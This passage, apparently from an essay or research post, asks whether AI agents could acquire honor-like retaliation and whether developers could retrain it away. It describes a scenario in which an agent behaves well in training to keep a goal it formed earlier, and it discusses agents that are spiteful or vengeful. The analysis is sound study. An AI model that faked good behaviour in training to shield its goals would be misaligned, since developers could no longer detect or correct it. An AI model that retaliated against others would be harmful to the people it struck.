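These alternatives make it unlikely that ordinary commerce between agents would select for honor-like retaliation. Excluding a cheat takes less effort than fighting it if accounts last, and reprisals rarely reach the offender if they don't. Selection for retaliation is more likely where agents take things without making a deal, for example by breaking into a system or overloading it with requests. Shunning works no better against these agents than against cattle raiders, and they are unlikely to leave a deposit that they could forfeit.

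The victim must still be able to identify and reach the thief, and must have no court that would help. Rival states and criminal groups fit this description better than shops do. Two governments may know whose agents attacked them and have no higher authority to complain to. This is an inference from the threshold and from human cases. A test of it could start by looking for retaliation among the agents of states and criminal groups, before looking among shopping agents.

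### Retraining against copying

Human honor norms seem to fade over decades, but a developer that runs its model on its own servers could replace every copy in a day. If the developer wanted to remove a retaliatory disposition and retraining worked, the disposition could disappear from those agents far faster than honor norms fade among humans.

The developer would first have to notice the disposition, which is hard when it deters well because the agent seldom has to retaliate. Testers would need to stage thefts, including ones that look secret, and judge the agent's response. Macé and colleagues want agents to be able to punish uncooperative behavior sometimes, but they admit that researchers still lack good tests for telling justified punishment from spite. Hammond and colleagues similarly regard willingness to punish as often essential to cooperation, but call vengefulness "a crude instrument"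 compared with carefully measured penalties.

Retraining could also fail. Macé and colleagues expect preferences to be more stable than other parts of an agent's behavior, because agents generally act to preserve them. In one scenario they consider, habits from early training become a goal, and the agent then behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. Correcting such an agent late would be difficult, so developers would need to remove the pressure toward revenge early. In another scenario, the result depends mainly on which behavior training rewards, so changing the rewards would be enough. Nobody knows which scenario is closer to the truth. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* describes the group's shift from measuring such traits to understanding how they emerge and how to steer them.

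Copying would make retaliation harder to correct. Some developers publish their models, and they can't retrain the copies people have downloaded. Agents' written strategies can pass from one model to the next in shared instructions or stored notes, and later models may learn from text that earlier agents produced. Retraining would then have to overcome a habit that the agent's surroundings keep reinforcing, as may happen with migrants who settle among people from home.

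Owners may also resist if they think a fierce reputation protects them. Macé and colleagues acknowledge that competitors might offer worse terms to an AI they regard as less spiteful, but expect the effect to be small, partly because competitors often won't know how spiteful an AI is. If competitors can't detect an AI's spite, it probably wasn't deterring many of them, so the owner would lose little by removing it.

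Owners whose agents were well known for reprisals would have the most to lose. If the developer retrained those agents not to retaliate and didn't announce it, thieves might stay away for a while because of what earlier versions had done. But thieves would expect all the copies to behave alike, so a single unanswered theft could end that protection for all of them.
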